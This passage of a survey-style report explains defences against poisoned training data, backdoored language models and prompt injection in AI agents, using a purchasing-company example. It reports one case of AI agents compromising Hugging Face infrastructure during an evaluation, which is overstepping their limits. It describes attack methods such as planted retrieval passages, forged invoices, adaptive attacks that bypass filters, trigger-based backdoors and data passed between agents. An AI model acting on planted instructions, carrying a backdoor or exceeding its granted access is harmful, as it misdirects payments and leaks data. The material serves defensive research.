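| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, as the vote was wrong on most images |

A model can learn something about digits from 20 examples, but photographs are harder, and splitting the photo dataset too finely made both accuracy and protection worse. Even the best CIFAR-10 result is modest, since nine records are less than 0.02% of the training set.

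Pretraining a large language model this way would be impractical. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens among 50 models wouldn't increase the total amount of training, but it would leave each model with only about 119 billion tokens and make it much weaker. Giving each model as much text as Olmo 3 had would require almost 300 trillion tokens, with no overlap between shards. At Olmo 3's reported training cost, training 50 such models would cost nearly $140 million, and larger commercial models would cost far more. Either way, the developer would have to run all 50 models to answer every question.

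The number of models also limits the protection. Even a unanimous vote among k models can withstand at most k/2 changes, so tolerating 100 planted documents would take at least 200 models. Finite Aggregation (2022), a refinement, reuses each record in several models according to a fixed pattern and achieves somewhat larger certificates. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, on the basis of an unproved conjecture, that both methods come within a constant factor of the best achievable protection if the underlying models learn as efficiently as possible from limited data. If that is right, the way to get better certificates is to build models that need fewer examples.

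Voting is more realistic in the later stages of training, because the datasets are smaller. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the certificates from fixed labels to generated text. In one experiment, 20 versions of a one-billion-parameter model were each trained on a different part of a preference dataset and voted on each token. An attacker altered 10% of the preference data to influence what the model wrote about a chosen name or topic. The attack succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against a single model, depending on the topic and settings, and less than 3% of the time against the ensemble.

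Those experimental results are not guarantees. Twenty models can withstand at most ten changes with certainty, and 10% of a preference dataset is far more than ten records. Voting also protects only the data that the developer has split. If all 20 models began as copies of one base model, a backdoor from pretraining could be in every copy and make them all vote the same way.

### Reading retrieved passages separately

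Voting takes much less compute in retrieval, because the company can reuse one model. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, so that a bad passage can't affect how the model reads the others. The method then combines the answers.

Combining them is harder than counting votes for a label, since "500", "500 units" and "the minimum is 500" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a keyword within one answer doesn't increase its count. Suppose the purchasing agent asks for a supplier's minimum order and retrieves ten passages:

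| Passages | What the model answers from each one alone | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Five current documents | 500 | 5 |
| One old price list | 250 | 1 |
| One forged price list | 5,000 | 1 |
| Three irrelevant passages | "I don't know" | Not counted |

The software keeps a keyword if its count reaches a threshold. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set the threshold at 3 or at 20% of the passages that gave an answer, whichever is lower. Seven passages gave an answer here, so the threshold is 1.4. Only "500" reaches it, and the model receives that keyword, without the passages, to write its final answer.

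The forger could do better by repeating the number in the old price list. "250" would then have a count of 2 and pass the threshold, so the model would have to choose between 250 and 500. "5,000" can never pass, because no honest passage contains it. To calculate the certificate, the software finds the keywords an attacker could push over the threshold this way and tests the model with every combination of them. If the model always answers correctly, no single planted passage can make it fail.

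For longer answers, RobustRAG works one token at a time. The model predicts the next token separately from each passage, and RobustRAG adds up the probabilities. A single passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so an attacker with one passage can't overturn the top token's lead if it is large enough. When the lead is small, RobustRAG can use the token the model would choose without any documents.

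The certificate holds as long as the attacker controls no more than a stated number of the retrieved passages, which was one in ten for the main tests. Those passages can contain any text and appear anywhere in the ranking, and the attacker may know the model, the question and every detail of the defence. On 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, a 7-billion-parameter model using the keyword method answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 38% of the questions, whatever the planted passage contained.

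Not all of the other questions were vulnerable. In tests with two kinds of actual attack, RobustRAG gave the attacker's chosen answer at most 15% of the time, compared with up to 100% for ordinary retrieval. It took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval. Its ten separate readings didn't take ten times as long because each reading is short.

The guarantee has some practical gaps. The scoring counted any reply that contained the right answer as correct, so a reply with both the right account number and a false one could pass. Calculating the certificate also requires clean passages and the correct answer, so the purchasing company can use it to evaluate the system on test questions but not to check whether today's reply is safe.

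The limit also applies to passages, and one document can supply several. If the software splits a forged contract into four passages, they might take up four of the ten places. The company could reduce the risk by grouping passages from the same source before the model reads them, but it would need reliable records of where each passage came from.

### Finding the documents that don't fit

Reading passages separately works poorly when an answer depends on combining several of them. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to remove the poisoned documents and let the model read the rest together. It looks for documents that affect a language model's internal state differently from the majority.

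A second, openly available model called the surrogate encoder first processes the question alone, and then the question with each document in turn. Each time, the software records the encoder's hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents what it has just read. For document i, the shift is

δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀

where h₀ is the hidden state for the question alone and hᵢ is the state with the document added. Any document about the minimum order will move the encoder in roughly the same direction, because they share a topic. The software subtracts the average shift to remove this common part. It also ignores parts of the hidden state that barely react, and caps unusually large shifts. What remains should reflect the particular claim that each document makes.

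The software then finds the geometric median of the shifts, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme values can't move a median far. If five documents give delivery times of 10, 11, 12, 12 and 100 days, the average is 29 but the median is 12. RAGSentinel scores each document by how far its shift points away from the geometric median and from its nearest neighbours. It discards the outliers and passes at most half the documents to the model that answers the question.

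Quan and colleagues prove that the filter passes on no poisoned documents if four conditions hold. Poisoned documents must make up less than half of those retrieved. The honest documents must produce similar shifts, and every poisoned document must produce a shift clearly different from that of every honest document. The resulting difference in scores must also exceed the margin the filter allows.

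This guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's because it assumes that the encoder can tell false claims from true ones, which is much of what a buyer would want to know. The company can't check that assumption for a live question without knowing which documents are poisoned. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that some false documents may not stand out.

In experiments, though, RAGSentinel's filter worked well. With one poisoned document among ten, attacks succeeded 3% to 11% of the time across three datasets, three models and three kinds of attack, compared with 24% to 65% without a defence. RobustRAG did about as well on some datasets, but 19% to 40% of attacks succeeded against it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. RAGSentinel took about a second per question, compared with about three seconds for RobustRAG and half a second without a defence.

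With no attack, RAGSentinel was less accurate than ordinary retrieval in some cases. It matched ordinary retrieval on one combination of model and dataset, but on another it scored 61% where ordinary retrieval scored 76%. Discarding half the documents probably explains some of this loss. Quan and colleagues also tested attacks that exploited knowledge of the method. These raised the attack success rate on HotpotQA to as much as 11%, but the attackers had no access to the encoder.

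### When most of the documents are wrong

If six of ten retrieved passages contain the same false account number, a vote will choose that number, and a filter that removes outliers may delete the four accurate passages. Xiang and colleagues point out that a person with no other information would be misled too.

The protection weakens well before that point. In the proof for RAGSentinel, the distance that poisoned documents can drag the estimated centre depends on the factor

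k / (k − 2k′)

where k is the number of documents retrieved and k′ is the number poisoned. With ten documents, the factor is 1.25 for one poisoned document and 5 for four, and at five the formula breaks down. The experiments followed a similar pattern. With two poisoned documents, attacks succeeded less than 14% of the time. With four or more, the model gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. RobustRAG's guaranteed accuracy also falls to zero when five of ten passages are poisoned.

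An attacker who can write to the document store may easily supply most of the retrieved passages. A common test of poisoning attacks plants five documents for each question and retrieves five, so every retrieved passage could be planted. Retrieving more passages helps, since five planted documents are a minority of 20. But Xiang and colleagues found smaller gains beyond ten passages, because lower-ranked passages are less relevant.

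Agreement among documents can also mislead the agent when nobody is attacking. If a supplier raises its minimum order, the first document with the new figure will conflict with every older one in the store, and a method based on consensus will favour the old figure. The same problem arises when a supplier changes its bank details. The purchasing company should therefore confirm new details with the supplier through a contact it already trusts, even if its documents agree.

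Most defences also address a narrower problem than attackers do. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 attack papers in their survey aimed at unknown future questions, for example by making an agent favour one company whenever the subject comes up. Only two of the 56 defence papers addressed this kind of attack. RobustRAG is among the defences that handle one known question at a time.

### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

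A developer who can't keep poisoned data out of the training set can look for its effects in the finished model. But the trigger is hard to find because there are far too many possibilities to try them all.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get around this by having the model reveal part of its own training data. Language models memorise some of what they learn, and the backdoored models in their tests reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, has four steps:

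1. **Extract text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings to get a variety of outputs.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs and picks out strings of characters that keep appearing, much as biologists search for recurring patterns in DNA.
3. **Score the fragments.** It places each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and measures how the model's internal behaviour changes.
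4. **Try the best candidates.** It tests the ten highest-ranked fragments on more questions and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

The third step uses a combination of signals. One is attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much weight to give each token when processing the others. When a trigger is present, the rest of the prompt gives it unusually little attention, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. A second signal is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

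H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible token. A normal question allows many replies, but a trigger tends to push the model towards the attacker's chosen one, so the entropy falls. The scanner also measures how unlikely the model's normal reply becomes once the fragment is there.

Backdoors often don't need an exact match to their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger could set off many of them. In one case the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

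The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which it had poisoned itself, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and five of the six that made it write insecure code. It missed some because the trigger never emerged as a repeated fragment, and others because the trigger didn't rank among the top ten. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 20%.

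The tests also favoured the scanner because half of the examples used to create each backdoor contained the trigger. A model trained on a few hundred poisoned pages among billions of others might not memorise them as strongly. The scanner's final step also needs a way to recognise bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues built one test for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that made the purchasing agent favour one supplier would require a different test, and someone would have to anticipate that behaviour to write it.

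Backdoors triggered by a meaning are harder to find than those triggered by a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to a subject and tone. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The team didn't run the full scanner, so this is evidence against one of its assumptions and not a measured failure rate. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Qin, Hua and colleagues report trying to recover such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on simple examples and failed on more realistic ones.

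Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several defences, and notes that scanning requires the model's weights. The purchasing company therefore can't scan the model it rents. It could ask the developer for scan results, or scan an open model before running it on its own computers.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

A company that logs what its agent retrieves can also investigate a wrong answer. RAGForensics uses a language model to look for the retrieved passages that led to a suspect answer, so that staff can remove them. This can only start once somebody has noticed a problem with the answer, and by then a payment based on it may have gone through.

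Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, propose a check that runs before the model answers. Their system, TRACE, measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the model's tendency to begin a confident answer:

influence of token i = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

Here x is the text the model reads, y is a stock opening such as "Yes, the answer is", and the gradient ∇ measures how much the probability of y would change with a small change to token i. TRACE picks the most influential words in each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It then looks for phrases that recur across passages. If the same phrases remain influential in a second test, TRACE raises an alarm and reports them. These phrases often include the answer the attacker wanted.

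In tests with five planted documents per question and five retrieved, TRACE's most sensitive settings detected 95% to 100% of poisoned retrievals on three models, compared with 85% to 99% for RAGForensics. TRACE took one to nine seconds per question, and RAGForensics took five to 17. With settings that balanced detection against false alarms, TRACE caught 88% of attacks and raised an alarm on 13% of harmless questions.

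TRACE uses agreement between passages as a warning sign, whereas RobustRAG and RAGSentinel rely on it. That makes TRACE useful when an attacker has planted most of the passages, but honest documents also agree with each other. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 questions that Chen and colleagues collected, for which at least three honest passages supported the right answer. The purchasing company can therefore use an alarm to decide which claim to check, but someone still has to find out whether the claim is true. Calculating the influence scores also requires access to the model's weights, so the company couldn't run TRACE directly on the model it rents.

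## The case for limiting what an agent may do with untrusted data

A company loses money to a forged account number only when a payment goes out, not when the number is stored or when the agent reads it. Supporters of containment assume that some bad data will always get through, so they put their main defence at the point where the agent acts.

Filters that block known attacks can fail when attackers adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that uses a language model to improve its attacks, knowing only whether each attempt succeeded. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter blocked every attack in a standard fixed set, but 28.0% of attacks got through after six rounds of rewriting. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that catching 99% of attacks is not good enough for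 security, because attackers will search for the remaining 1%.

According to a rule of thumb in Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a mistake or an attacker's text can cause an agent to do anything it can do for its user. The purchasing company controls which tools the agent has and when they run, but not what suppliers write or what the model learned in training.

### Labels that follow the data

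Information-flow control means labelling data by trustworthiness and carrying the labels through every computation that uses it. Security researchers worked out the theory in the 1970s, long before language models. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents with two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). When a computation combines two values, the result takes the lower level of trust:

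T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

A summary of a thousand trusted documents and one untrusted email is therefore untrusted.

A second label lists who may read the data, and combining two values keeps only the readers they share. Suppose the buyer and supplier A may read A's quote, and the buyer and supplier B may read B's. Only the buyer may read a table that compares them:

{buyer, A} ∩ {buyer, B} = {buyer}

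A policy then sets which labels each tool accepts. In the strictest version, a tool with serious consequences runs only if the decision to call it and all the values it receives are trusted. A tool that sends information runs only if every recipient is allowed to read that information. Ordinary software checks these rules just before each call, so persuasive wording in a document has no effect on the check.

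### A changed bank account number

Suppose a supplier's latest invoice gives a new account number, and an employee asks the agent to pay the invoice. The company's policy requires the decision to pay and the account number to come from trusted sources. The amount can come from an untrusted source, up to the limit in the purchase order.

| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Request to pay the invoice | Employee | Trusted |
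| Account ending 4417 | Supplier register, which only finance can edit | Trusted |
| Account ending 9052 | Invoice | Untrusted |
| Amount of £8,200 | Invoice | Untrusted |
| Limit of £8,500 | Purchase order | Trusted |
| The agent's conclusion about which account is current | Register and invoice | Untrusted |

If the agent tries to pay 9052, the software blocks the call. The agent might conclude that the invoice must be right because it is newer than the register, but that conclusion inherits the invoice's label, so the software still blocks the payment. A payment of £8,200 to 4417 goes through.

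The software does not check whether the invoice is forged, so it also blocks a genuine change of bank. Someone in finance has to confirm the new number through a known contact and enter it in the register. Security engineers call this deliberate upgrade in trust "endorsement".

If the model that plans the payment reads the whole invoice, all of its later output is untrusted, including an instruction to pay the correct account. A useful system has to keep the invoice away from the planner while still letting the agent use the invoice's contents.

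### CaMeL

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. It stores its results under names such as "invoice-account", which the privileged model can pass to a tool without receiving their contents. An instruction hidden in an invoice therefore reaches only the model that can't use tools.

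Google DeepMind researchers pointed out a gap in this arrangement in 2025, when they introduced a system called CaMeL. The quarantined model could return the thief's account number, and the privileged model would pass it to the payment tool without seeing it.

In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. To pay the invoice, the program would fetch the file, ask the quarantined model for the account number and amount, and call the payment tool. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. When the program reaches the payment, the interpreter can trace the account number to the invoice and either stop or ask the user.

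*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent makes only the tool calls in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows. If the plan is to pay overdue invoices today and schedule the rest, a forger could bring a payment forward but couldn't add one.

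The privileged model must write the whole program before it sees any file, which makes some work hard or impossible. Estimates of the lost performance vary widely. Most are based on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and kept task performance comparable. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. But with no attack present, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own rival design.

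Setup may explain part of the difference. In CaMeL, the model writes a program to handle each tool's output before seeing an example, so it needs an exact description of the format. Peters-Gill and colleagues supplied these descriptions when they tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents share. Averaged over five models, agents using CaMeL completed 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks than unprotected agents. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the gap was 13.4 points.

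### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues designed, lets the agent plan as it goes. After each tool call, the planner receives the trusted parts of the result. If the conversation is still trusted, FIDES replaces any untrusted part with a variable name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model process it. It can also open the variable, but doing so makes the whole conversation untrusted.

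Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden text to choose its next step. It can send the quarantined model a query with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the invoice gives a different account from the register. A yes or no is too short to carry an instruction, so the policy may let the agent act on it. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer, so the company should allow this only where a wrong answer is tolerable.

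Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of secret data to places an attacker can see. Someone who watches which tools the agent calls might still infer a little about that data. Preventing this would mean banning almost every public action after the agent has read anything secret.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks worked against an ordinary agent. FIDES without its policy checks let 21 through, because the planner sometimes opened a variable and obeyed what it found. With the checks on, none succeeded. The checks also stopped legitimate work, as the share of tasks each agent completed without an attack shows:

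| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES outperformed the ordinary agent under the same policies in every category except travel, where the policy allowed many tools to run after the agent had read untrusted data. Its average lead was about 8 points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

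The banking column is the most relevant to a purchasing agent, and FIDES reduced the work completed there by nearly half. Many of these failures were intentional, because the task required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy exists to prevent. A company could recover some of the loss by moving payment details into a register that the agent can trust, but someone would have to maintain it.

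### Teams of agents and the first products

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and protecting each one separately isn't enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent fetched job applicants' details through a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database had no effect on the coordinator or the database agent. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

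Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because the data loses its untrusted label when it passes between agents. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any such team with at least one untrusted data source has some task on which this can happen. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects the instructions if any part of them came from a tool. The data keeps its labels and stays hidden from the receiving agent's planner.

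They tested the remedy on a version of AgentDojo for teams, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL completed 3.2 points fewer tasks than separate CaMeL agents. The gap was less than one point with the two strongest models.

In the same experiment, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. If models keep improving, companies may wonder why they should give up useful work for a formal guarantee. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to their target, and cite large-scale tests in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model. For a tool that moves money, even a low failure rate could be expensive if attackers can keep trying.

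Other 2026 designs extend the approach. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes branches in advance for what might appear, a quarantined model reads the screenshots, and the agent stops if a separate check suggests an attack. Before a plan runs, CaMeLoT verifies it with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. This addresses a complaint in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) that even restricted Python is hard to analyse in advance. *Flowsh* (2026) brings information-flow control to the shell, the program through which many agents run commands.

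Products have begun to appear, though the main examples are experimental. In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that the company had added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft and GitHub have also built a version into GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, but users must switch it on, and it enforces policies for only some of GitHub's tools.

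Microsoft acknowledges that the Agent Framework version relies on developers to label each data source and treats any source they forget as trusted and public. A purchasing company that forgot to label its invoice reader would have no protection from forged invoices. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, and Microsoft is asking developers whether they would find that default acceptable.

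### Fewer tools, sandboxes and human approval

Simpler controls can limit an agent without tracking every value. Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its job requires. For example, the purchasing agent could be allowed to propose payments but not send them. Progent, a 2025 system, narrows the permissions further for each request. In tests by Ma and colleagues with GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. Progent lowered ordinary task completion by at most seven percentage points, far less than CaMeL did in most of their tests.

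Permissions alone can't separate a good use of a tool from a bad one. An agent that pays suppliers needs a payment tool, and a thief would want it to use that same tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* makes the same point about email, where an agent with permission to send messages can leak secrets in a plausible-looking message. A company can reduce the risk by restricting the payment tool's arguments, for example with a maximum payment and a list of approved accounts.

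A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. If a malicious document causes the agent to run a command, the sandbox limits the damage, but only if the agent cannot get out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

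Human confirmation is the most familiar safeguard, and the purchasing company already has someone in finance approve each payment. Microsoft warns that frequent approval requests make people less vigilant. Willison shares this concern, noting that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing message when jet-lagged.

With labels, a system can make approval more effective by asking for it only when a call breaks a policy and by explaining the problem. "Approve payment of £8,200?" is easy to approve without checking, but an approver who sees both account numbers, and that the new one came from an emailed PDF, has a reason to phone the supplier.

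Some tasks remain unsafe because the user has delegated too much. Ma and colleagues compare requests that state every detail, requests that refer the agent to a file ("Pay the bill in" a named file), and requests to do everything on an online to-do list. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, fixed attacks succeeded on 87.5% of the to-do-list tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% of the other two kinds. Progent and two similar systems kept the rate to 11% or less on all three. On many of the open-ended tasks, though, Progent and one of the others did so by allowing only tools that read data, which left the agent unable to carry out the list. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, welcomes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that openly accepts this loss of capability and proposes designs that deliberately prevent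 agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

### Recording what the agent did

Signed records of a file's origin don't show what an agent later did with the file. *Trust by design* (Wee, 2026) argues that autonomous systems raise the separate question of what the system did and under whose authority. Execution provenance is the record of what an agent read, stored and did during a task, and how those steps relate. For the disputed invoice, it would connect the employee's request to the retrieved file, the extracted account number, the blocked payment and the person who then approved or refused it.

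*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents this record as a graph and distinguishes two kinds of link. One shows that a piece of data influenced an action, and the other shows that it supported the action as evidence. For example, a false note in the agent's memory can cause a payment without justifying it. An investigator needs the first kind of link to find everything the note affected, and the second to judge whether the agent had good grounds to pay.

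Wang and colleagues' survey covers 71 works, including 26 benchmarks and datasets. Some benchmarks test whether an agent cites its sources or resists malicious tool results, but none tests the complete chain from what an agent reads to what it does by following a false claim through retrieval, memory and action. Wang and colleagues also found few reports of tamper-evident or attested traces. The survey may have missed some relevant research because it started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, and 17 of the 71 works had not been peer reviewed.

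Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want records that can also settle who is responsible. They argue that provenance should measure each party's contribution to a harm, trace it through the agent's actual steps, and arrive early enough for someone to intervene. They define the contribution of party p to harm ω in a run τ as

κ = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

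where τ₋ₚ is the same run without p's relevant decisions. Suppose the chance of paying the thief was 60% as the system ran, and would have been 5% if the maker of the PDF reader had removed hidden text. The maker's contribution is 0.55. If the company could have cut the chance to zero by checking accounts against its register, its contribution is 0.60. Hu and colleagues would then divide responsibility in proportion to these figures among the parties who could reasonably have foreseen the harm, with any remainder going to institutions such as regulators.

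Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the alternative runs. The probabilities would therefore be estimates, and the parties would have good reason to dispute them. Hu and colleagues also call explicit provenance the only viable basis for responsibility, which seems too strong, because a contract could make the agent's supplier pay for misdirected payments without measuring anyone's causal share. The case for timely records is better, because a log that somebody reads the next morning is too late to stop a payment.

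The most developed attempt at tamper-evident records is TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), which has no connection with the poisoning detector of the same name. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the security company OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute developed it, and OPAQUE contributed it to the non-profit Linux Foundation (2026) in August. Software on specially protected hardware produces a signed record of an agent's run. The fields in *TRACE v0.1* include:

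| Field | What an auditor can check | What the field leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the model's weights | Whether the approved model ran | Whether its training data contained poison |
| Measurement of the computing environment | Whether the expected software ran on genuine protected hardware | Whether that software has flaws |
| Hash of the policy, and whether the system enforced it | Which rules applied | Whether the rules were any good |
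| Hash of the tool log, and the number of calls | Whether anyone has altered the saved log | Whether the tools returned true information |

The record also shows how sensitive the data was. It contains only a hash of the tool log, so the company must keep the full log if it wants to investigate.

TRACE had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, according to the Linux Foundation, but downloads don't show how many agents use it for real work. Version 0.1 is a preview that may still change.

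### What labels miss

Labels tend to spread. In Microsoft's framework, one untrusted document makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the agent explicitly drops it. A purchasing agent reads outside documents all day, so a cautious policy could soon send most of its work to a human. Hiding text in variables slows the spread. Researchers are also trying to identify which inputs influenced a model's answer, so that the answer inherits only their labels, but a mistake could let an attack through.

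The labels also have to be correct and stay attached to the data. GitHub's tools label files from private repositories as trusted, which is reasonable unless someone with access adds a malicious file. A memory system that drops labels would let notes from untrusted files return as trusted data. The company therefore needs good provenance records for containment to work, because the software can't label a document sensibly without information about where it came from.

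Harmful text can still mislead a person. Costa and colleagues treat an answer to the user as harmless, so their policies don't block it. A planted document could make the quarantined model leave a safety defect out of its summary or praise an unsuitable supplier, and an employee who believed the summary might then place the order without the agent. The interface could mark the summary as untrusted, but the employee would still have to check it against another source.

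Data that a model learned from in training has no label. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trustworthy. Suppose poisoned training data had taught the planner to pay a thief whenever an employee mentioned a certain supplier. The planner would supply the thief's account number in the payment call. The software would label the number trusted and let the payment through if the conversation contained no untrusted document.

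A rule that the account must match the supplier register would stop a payment to an unregistered account, however the data was labelled. Spending limits, sandboxes and withholding tools also work regardless of why the model chose an action, so they can contain a backdoor that makes the agent issue a command. None of these controls would stop a backdoor that made the agent favour one approved supplier, since every payment would go to a registered account for a permitted amount.

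## The case for planning security layer by layer

In most companies, different people would run the defences described so far. At the purchasing company, platform engineers look after the servers, a data team looks after the supplier documents, a machine-learning team trains the invoice classifier, and finance keeps the supplier register. An intruder with a stolen server password could edit an invoice in the document store and wait for the classifier's next training round. The platform engineers would see a valid login, the data team would see a change from an authorised account, and the machine-learning team would get its training files from the usual place. The attack would succeed even if every team followed its own security checklist.

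Supporters of layered planning want all the teams to work from one map of the system and to ask, for each part, what an attacker could do there and what that would make possible elsewhere. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that effective defence needs controls coordinated across layers, not isolated fixes. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, point out that ordinary security scanners miss cases where one layer wrongly trusts another. For example, a scanner that examined the document store and the classifier separately might pass both even if one wrongly trusted the other.

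A shared map can also expose work that nobody is doing. The data team may consider the agent's saved notes part of its software, while the software developers consider them data. Until someone lists the notes as something to protect, neither team has a reason to check them.

### STRIDE and where it falls short

Many engineers do this kind of analysis, known as threat modelling, with STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), a security company's guide. The name comes from six kinds of threat:

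| Category | Meaning | Example at the purchasing company |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A thief emails an invoice in a supplier's name |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | An intruder edits an invoice in the store |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that no record can prove | An employee denies having approved a payment |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong people | The agent sends one supplier's quote to a rival |
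| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Someone floods the agent with requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers beyond those granted | An agent that may only propose payments finds a way to send them |

A team draws a diagram of the system's users, programs, data stores and data flows, then goes through the six categories for each part. This is easiest when every part has a fixed role. Bishop Fox argues that an agent has no fixed role, because it acts as a user, a service and a data pipeline at the same time.

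Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that STRIDE also lacks the scope to deal with data poisoning. That is only partly right, since STRIDE covers tampering, which includes an intruder editing a training file. But someone who publishes a false web page that a developer later collects for training has changed only their own page, so a team looking for unauthorised changes could easily overlook it. Huang also reviews five other established frameworks, including LINDDUN for privacy and OCTAVE for organisational risk, and finds that each would need additions to cover attacks on AI.

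### The seven layers of MAESTRO

Huang, who co-chairs the Cloud Security Alliance's working groups on AI safety, proposed MAESTRO in February 2025. The name stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome. It divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. **Foundation models:** the core model on which the agent runs.
2. **Data operations:** databases, search indexes and the software that retrieves documents.
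3. **Agent frameworks:** the toolkits that developers use to build the agent.
4. **Deployment and infrastructure:** the servers or cloud services that run everything.
5. **Evaluation and observability:** tests, logs and monitoring.
6. **Security and compliance:** controls that cut across all the other layers.
7. **Agent ecosystem:** the users, business applications and other agents that this agent deals with.

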